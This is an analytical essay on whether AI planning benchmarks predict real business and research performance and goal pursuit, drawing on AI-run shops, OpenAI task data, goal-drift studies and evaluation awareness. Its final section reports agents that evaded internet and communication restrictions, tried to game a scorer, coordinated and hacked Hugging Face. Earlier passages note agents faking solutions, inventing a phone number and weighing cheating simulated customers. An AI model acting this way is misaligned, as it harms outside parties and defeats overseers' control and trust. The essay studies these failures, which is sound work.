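The better results also didn't extend to customers who tried to trick the agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that when Anthropic handed the shop to journalists at the Wall Street Journal, the journalists got it to give everything away.

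Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson is now satisfied with the real vending machines. In June 2026, he said he didn't think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In the simulation, however, even the best agent earns only about a quarter of Andon's estimated maximum. That estimate may be too high, or the real machines may be easier to run because they have human helpers and a captive market of office workers.

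### A boutique and a café

Andon moved on to harder businesses. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave it to a Claude-based agent called Luna, which hired two full-time workers. Andon formally employs them, so their pay doesn't depend on the agent's decisions. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a boutique that sells games, tote bags and books about AI. Petersson said in his 2026 talk that the shop was doing poorly, but gave no figure.

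He gave a figure for a café in Stockholm, which lost 6,000 over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. He didn't name the currency, which matters because a dollar is worth roughly ten Swedish kronor. Andon then gave the café to GPT-5.5, which seemed to be doing better after about a month, but the café had still lost money overall, even without counting fixed costs.

| Business | Model | Result | What else affected it |
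|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | Few tools, customers who tested its limits |
| Office shop, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Few weeks with a loss | New tools, instructions, sites and helper agents |
| San Francisco boutique | A Claude model | Doing poorly | Human staff, a much larger choice of products |
| Stockholm café, first operator | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost 6,000 over a few months | Unusual demand from newspaper coverage of the opening |
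| Stockholm café, second operator | GPT-5.5 | Apparently better after a month | Took over an established café with less publicity |

The café's results before and after it changed models can't be compared fairly, because Gemini ran the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. The two models also made opposite mistakes. Gemini gave a customer a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered publicity to a claimed 17,000 followers. Petersson thought that publicity might have been worth the price of a coffee. A single profit figure could obscure both errors, because giving away too much and giving away too little can reduce profit by the same amount.

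GPT-5.5 made its most revealing mistake when Andon's staff asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It analysed the sales records and concluded that the current hours were best because the café sold nothing outside them. But the café had never opened outside those hours, so the records contained no evidence of whether customers would have come.

To find out whether customers would come earlier, the agent would have had to open early for a week or two and count them. At worst, this would have cost a few hours of wages. The agent can't discover the mistake from its records alone, because each day the café keeps the same hours adds apparent evidence for those hours. This problem doesn't arise in Vending-Bench, because a vending machine never closes. A similar problem could arise with prices, since an agent that has only charged $2 has no evidence about how $2.50 would sell. But the final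 balance would show only that the agent earned less than it might have.

Andon's agents also run radio stations, where they showed another weakness that matters for long plans. One station sold an advertising slot for $250, but the stations spent money almost as soon as it came in, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. In this respect, the real businesses resembled the simulated ones in CEO-Bench, where most models also failed to turn an early investment into a later profit.

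### Replaying a real moment

Even a detailed record of one café or radio station can't show how often a mistake would happen. When a listener asked a station run by Gemini for a song associated with Nazi marches, the agent played it. That proves the failure is possible, but it might happen in one station in a hundred or in every one, and Andon can't open a hundred stations to find out.

Petersson's remedy is to copy the business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done and read so far, and continue the copy as a simulation. He says that starting from a real history makes the agent less likely to treat its surroundings as a test. The evaluator can also repeat the next decision as often as necessary. His team replayed the song request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude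 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. A model with no failures in 25 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 13%, by the Wilson formula.

All 25 trials share one station's history, so they estimate how a model behaves at that moment, not across many stations. The method also suits single decisions better than long plans, because the realism comes from the copied history, and the longer the copy runs, the more of the agent's experience comes from simulated customers.

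The café's opening hours illustrate the limit. An evaluator could copy the café 25 times, ask each copy to justify its hours and count how many repeat the mistake, which would give a useful error rate. But the copies couldn't show how much money longer hours would bring in, because a simulator built from the café's sales records has no information about early customers either.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

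AI companies have much larger samples, because their researchers give agents work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures the results. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out cases where the outcome is unclear. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

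OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), a November update, gives success rates for agents working on their own. The last two rows of the table are estimates. They use the same formula for a falling failure rate as the earlier estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, with task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
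|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 35 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 3 minutes | About 10 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because two points determine each curve exactly and most of the implied horizons lie outside the range of the data. Still, the shape parameter κ is 0.47 for March and 0.44 for October, close to the 0.48 for Opus 4.5. Real tasks and benchmark tasks seem to produce similarly flat curves, with many failures on short tasks and a fair number of successes on long ones.

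The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A benchmark made up mostly of one kind of task would therefore poorly predict success at another, even within the same company. The article also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

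### Naam's objection and the replies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to make the best-known argument that benchmarks exaggerate real ability. It compares his 80% horizons for real research, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, with the horizons that benchmark trends predict. He uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's general capability index. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long. Naam attributes the gap to task selection, because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

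Part of the gap may arise because METR measured human times using people new to each task. As Naam acknowledges, METR estimated that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for that kind of expert, dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. These are still large, but much easier to explain by messiness.

Using an 80% success rate also widens the gap. When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon depends mostly on how often very short tasks fail, and a ten-minute task may fail because the request was vague or a tool was broken. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such cases and says the conclusion barely changes. At a 50% success rate, though, the implied horizon for October is about 18 times shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, compared with Naam's factor of 33 at 80%.

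Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. Take an invented example in which an agent gets better at both easy and hard tasks:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Tasks delegated | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 10% | 90 easy, 10 hard | 73% |
| Autumn | 90% | 30% | 40 easy, 60 hard | 54% |

The agent's overall success rate falls by 19 points because its users now trust it with harder work. The rate can also rise if people learn what an agent is good at and stop giving it anything else. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement it measured. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

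Human involvement also makes benchmark scores harder to compare with real work. A benchmark task has to contain everything the agent needs, because nobody will be there to answer questions. In real work, a researcher can start with a vague request and clarify it later, which is often quicker than writing full instructions. Counting every clarification as a failure of the agent understates what it could have done with a complete request, but treating assisted successes as unassisted overstates how long it can work alone.

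Naam also says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. But the 50% estimates in the table nearly kept pace with the benchmark. They grew almost fourfold in seven months, doubling about every 3.7 months, compared with the 3.6 months reported for the benchmark horizon of the newest models. Naam may still be right about very reliable work, which improves more slowly on his figures, and part of OpenAI's growth may reflect delegation. Still, the data fit a large, fairly steady gap at least as well as a widening one.

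Agents that often fail could still speed up research a great deal if somebody can check their work. At peak times, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, according to Infobae. METR studied the effect of AI on research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its judgement that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Naam points out that Anthropic had METR remove the most important evidence, and that an analysis by two economists attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of its AI research from start to finish, although agents are automating some parts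 of it.

The length of task an agent can do alone therefore isn't a reliable guide to how useful it is to a company, or vice versa. Naam is right that a one-week horizon on a benchmark doesn't show that an agent can do a week of real research alone.

### Testing agents in the open

Naam stresses that benchmarks can make agents look better than they are, but they can also make agents look worse. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why both errors occur.

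Scores can overstate how well a system does real work because developers can train on any task precise enough for a program to mark. A system may then pass the test without doing everything real users require. On SWE-bench, for example, a repair to real software counts as successful if it passes a set of automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass.

Scores can be too low because an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a picture puzzle that a website uses to keep out robots. A person could solve the puzzle in seconds, but nobody can watch hundreds of benchmark runs to step in. Cost can also keep scores too low. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and no benchmark could repeat that hundreds of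 times.

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a supplement. An evaluator gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world, and lets people remove incidental obstacles. The evaluator then reads the records closely. Project Vend is one of their examples.

In their own first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they were interested in the rest of the process, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose open harness, and gave it nearly full control of a virtual Mac. Setup took about eight hours of work and cost about $50.

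The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app within 45 minutes, then checked its status every five minutes during Apple's ten-day review. Apple accepted the app, which went on sale with a broken sound switch. The project cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The remaining $975 or so paid for 2,880 status checks at about 34 cents each, so hourly checks would have cost roughly $80 in total.

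Two mistakes stand out in the records. The agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it earlier, so somebody had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for the real one. A benchmark that allowed no help would have scored the run as a failure, even though the agent could do almost all of the work. A benchmark that checked only whether the app reached the store would have scored it as a success despite the false phone number.

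The experiment shows that measuring a horizon in calendar time can also be misleading. The project lasted ten days, but the agent spent nearly all of it waiting. The agent had to resume its work after interruptions, which is part of pursuing long-term goals, but it never had to choose an action on the first day for its effect on the tenth.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. By the Wilson formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say that such evaluations can show what an agent can do but can't rank models. They see these evaluations mainly as an early warning. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

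Evaluators also have to say in advance what a success would mean. Anthropic's compiler could compile Linux, a very large operating system, but users complained that it failed on a beginner's first program without extra set-up. The result was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. Evaluators also have to account for human help. In a project to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer, two agents working alone failed and faked solutions, while one of them succeeded with human guidance, so the success was partly due to the people who guided it.

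### The third premise

The third premise holds fairly well when the real job closely resembles the test, the agent gets clear feedback, and a person deals with incidental obstacles. Agents have found suppliers, hired staff and taken an app through Apple's review, so some of the abilities they show in simulations carry over to real work.

Planning test scores do not reliably carry over to real work. The office shop lost money to customers who argued, and the café agent drew the wrong lesson from records shaped by its own opening hours. Anyone using a planning score should therefore list what the job demands that the test leaves out. For a shop, that might include handling dishonest customers and making decisions whose results can hide the fact that they were wrong.

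It is hard to say how much weight a planning benchmark score should get, because nobody has enough comparable deployments to calculate how well scores correlate with real-world performance. AI companies could come closest to measuring this at a reasonable cost. For example, OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of the tasks its researchers delegated to AI in March, restore the code and files as they were, and give the same tasks to each new model. Experts who don't know which model did the work would judge the results. Using the same tasks would prevent changes in what researchers delegate from affecting the comparison between models. Comparing the results with each model's earlier benchmark scores would then show how well those scores predict performance on real research work.

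## Whether a model that can plan will pursue a goal

The fourth premise is that a system will apply its ability to a goal and keep pursuing it. An agent whose skills carry over fully from the test to the haulage firm might still not use them. For example, it may be able to chase an unpaid invoice but leave it until the firm runs out of cash.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. An agent that negotiates a good fuel price once, without help or luck, has shown that it can. To learn whether it usually negotiates, its owner has to watch many ordinary purchases, including ones where nobody reminds it. Planning tests measure capability, and testers try to bring it out by stating the goal clearly and removing distractions. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the system does when the goal is vague or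 the task takes a long time.

It also matters where the goal comes from. The owner assigns the agent a goal, such as ending the year with a profit, but the agent may then adopt goals nobody mentioned. Some of these, called instrumental goals, serve the assigned goal, like keeping customers' trust, and others don't. An agent that neglects the assigned goal wastes the owner's money, but one that pursues a goal nobody gave it can be dangerous, and more so if it plans well. A model could do both, so neglecting the assigned goal doesn't make it harmless.

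### How much of its ability a model uses

To measure commitment to an assigned goal, Everitt and colleagues first estimated how well each model could do if it used its full capabilities. Their tests involve three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Suppose one block is 8 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm. A model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about a third of the time. If it measures each 16 times and averages the results, it will be wrong about 4% of the time.

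There are four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, and just state the answer.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the same division and build it, while the simulation replaces about a fifth of the actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
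- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

Each task breaks down into subtasks that the researchers could test separately. For information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a fully committed model 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and noted how tall that tower really was. The average is the predicted score. A second simulation, which picks two blocks at random, gives the score of a system that makes no use of its abilities. The measure is then

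goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

Suppose random play scores 20 points, and a model is predicted to score 80 but scores 50. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, because it achieved half of the predicted improvement over random play. A less capable model that is predicted to score 40 and scores 40 has a goal-directedness of 1, even though it did worse on the task.

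The researchers ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

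Several models were fully goal-directed on the cognitive task, so they didn't underuse their abilities on every task. The weakness resembles that of the Civilization agents, which seldom checked on their rivals. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score a little, but not to the predicted level.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test in which a tower kept collapsing and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks involving blocks. The researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the simulation's replies, so how current models would do is unknown.

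### Low ability or low commitment

The measure depends on the predicted score, which could be wrong. A model might be good at measuring and stacking blocks, but bad at working out that it should measure them first. If 50 points is really the best it can do, its goal-directedness in the example is 1, not 0.5, and poor planning rather than lack of effort explains its score.

Everitt and colleagues answer that the models' written reasoning nearly always described the right approach, and that text length didn't explain the drop either. This is convincing for information gathering, where a model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro described the right approach but didn't follow it. It is weaker for the other three tasks, because the researchers had to add a hint that a model's first division might not be the best. Developers also train models to finish promptly and keep their answers short, so a model that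 stops after one measurement may be pursuing that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate ability from commitment by examining a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls, one move at a time. They then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to identify from these activations how the model represented each square, which produced a rough map of the grid as the model represents it. The probe got about 70% of the squares right.

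A move that is wrong in the actual grid may still be right on the map decoded from the model. In that case, the model is heading for the goal but is mistaken about where things are. If the move is wrong on both, the model may not be heading for the goal. On average, 58% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in mazes.

This is a promising way to meet the objection, but the evidence is still thin. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. The decoded map also accounts for slightly fewer of the model's moves than the real grid does (83% against 87%), though an accurate picture of what the model believed should account for more. The researchers attribute this to blurring, because the probe often marks several neighbouring squares as the goal. When they altered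 the activations directly, the moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe reads.

In the same study, the model sometimes pursued a goal it had not been given. Some grids contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. It still reached the real goal in nearly every run, so the distraction had little effect here.

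### Goal drift

A grid task takes a few dozen moves, but the haulage firm's agent has to keep the same goal for a year. Over a long run, an agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards the opposite goal, in this case profit, without ordering it to change.

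The drift score compares this run with one without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal briefly, all four models drifted. When the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only one, removed most of the drift.

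Some of that drift may have been reasonable. The emails came from the fund's own staff and investors, and a human manager with a one-line mandate might also change course if they all complained.

This excuse is weaker in a harder test, where the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit only until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues tested whether the temporary goal would become permanent, which they call intrinsification. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares even after 64 rounds, and held almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens. The models were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones, so the drift came mostly from failing to act.

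Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone didn't cause it. When they replaced the agents' own past replies with random text, the agents increasingly failed to return to their goal. The researchers conclude that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although few of the correlations supporting this were statistically significant. Such copying would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in the running-total task.

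In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They also had a newer model continue a run that GPT-4o mini had begun, with the run's full history in its context.

| Test in the investment simulation | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|
| 30 rounds of pressure | Practically no drift |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered fully; Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning drifted further |
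| Taking over after a temporary goal of 32 rounds | Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds |
| Continuing its own run after the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt | GPT and Gemini models switched; Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept to the old goal |

Many of the models that failed after taking over had identified the right goal. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the holdings they inherited from GPT-4o mini. If a haulage firm replaced its agent and gave the new one the old one's records, the new agent could likewise fail to cancel bad contracts that it would never have signed.

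It is hard to say how often this would happen. All the takeovers in the pressure test started from a single GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have been easier or harder to recover from. Most models recovered well in a second simulation, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the choices there were simpler. They also found that a model's tendency to obey the system prompt over a contradictory user poorly predicted whether it would drift.

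### Simulated customers

An agent that believes it is being tested may pursue its goal differently. Petersson describes a Vending-Bench run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated, so nobody would suffer. A tester can't tell from this whether the model would cheat a real customer or had only decided that the rules of a game don't matter.

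Three hypothetical agents show why the test result doesn't answer the question. Each recognises the simulation half the time, and each believes the customers in a real shop are real.

| | Refunds withheld when it thinks the customer is simulated | Refunds withheld when it thinks the customer is real | Result in the test | Result in a real shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
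| Agent B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent C | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

All three agents get the same test result, but agent A is honest with real customers, while agent C is honest only when it suspects a test. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents like C, and argue that no test can show that a sufficiently capable agent is safe. Agent A is also risky because it would cheat real people if it mistook them for simulated ones.

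Asking an agent whether it is in a simulation doesn't help much in finding out what it believes. When Petersson asked an agent in a copy of the San Francisco boutique, it said it was running a real store. It may have believed that, or it may have answered as a shop manager would. Replays of real businesses seem to reduce agents' suspicion mainly in the first few turns.

Planning scores could also be misleading if an agent believes it is in a simulation. An agent that thinks the money is imaginary may take risks that it would avoid with a real firm's account, or may not bother to collect a small debt.

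### The attack on Hugging Face

If planning scores predict real-world goal pursuit, a clear case of it should have been predictable from earlier scores. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

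OpenAI gives its account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, give another in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to make the scoring program accept a false success. Within hours, they had worked out the strings it required, but they believed it would also check how they had found them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI places more emphasis on the agents'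 search for solutions online. The scoring program didn't actually check how agents had found the strings, and the agents' scores didn't improve.

On 8 July, agents set up an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Some had found the right string days earlier and kept going. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

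Whether this was the assigned goal depends partly on how it is described. OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation, which fits how the episode began. Later, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Nobody had assigned that goal, and agents picked it up from other agents' messages. This somewhat resembles inheriting drift from another model's history, except that these agents often recognised that they were leaving their task. They also recognised that they were in a test and that Hugging Face was a real company outside it, but they still acted beyond the test.

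No planning score is known to have pointed to the attack. The early signs that OpenAI's technical report describes were agents' actions. In May, agents in training were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

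OpenAI used the main model only internally, so outsiders had no planning scores for it. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does have public scores. Its mixed results in the simulated businesses don't distinguish it from other models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, suggests that the investigator who wrote it had not expected the attack either.

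Measures of propensity would have been more useful. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had probed the limits of their surroundings increasingly often, and that the training had reinforced this. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it had trained the model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work". In most tests, persistence counts in a model's favour. In the block tests, for example, rebuilding a fallen tower is a sign of goal-directedness. The formula from those tests doesn't apply to an impossible task, because a fully committed model would do no better than a random one and the denominator would be zero. Planning tests that include unsolvable tasks could also record what the model does when it gets stuck.

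The incident proves that agents can pursue a goal for days in the real world, in large numbers and without human direction, but not how often they would. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined the message board. Of the 533 active on it when the attack began to grow quickly, more than 90% took part. But these agents read one another's messages and mostly ran on the same model, so the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. The conditions were also unusual, with impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and a model trained to persist. The attack drew on hacking skill and cooperation as well as planning, so it can't show how much planning ability alone contributed.

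### The fourth premise

The fourth premise holds for some models in some conditions, and planning scores do little to predict which. The newest models in these studies kept to an assigned goal under pressure that had made earlier models deviate from it, but several stopped pursuing it when they took over another model's work. The wording of the prompt and the history in the context strongly affected whether models pursued the goal, even though their planning ability hadn't changed.

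Operators can probably prevent much of an agent's drift from its task by giving clear instructions and reviewing what a new agent inherits. But weak commitment to the assigned goal should do little to reassure people worried about harm. In July, agents abandoned their assigned tasks and worked hard for days on something nobody had asked for.
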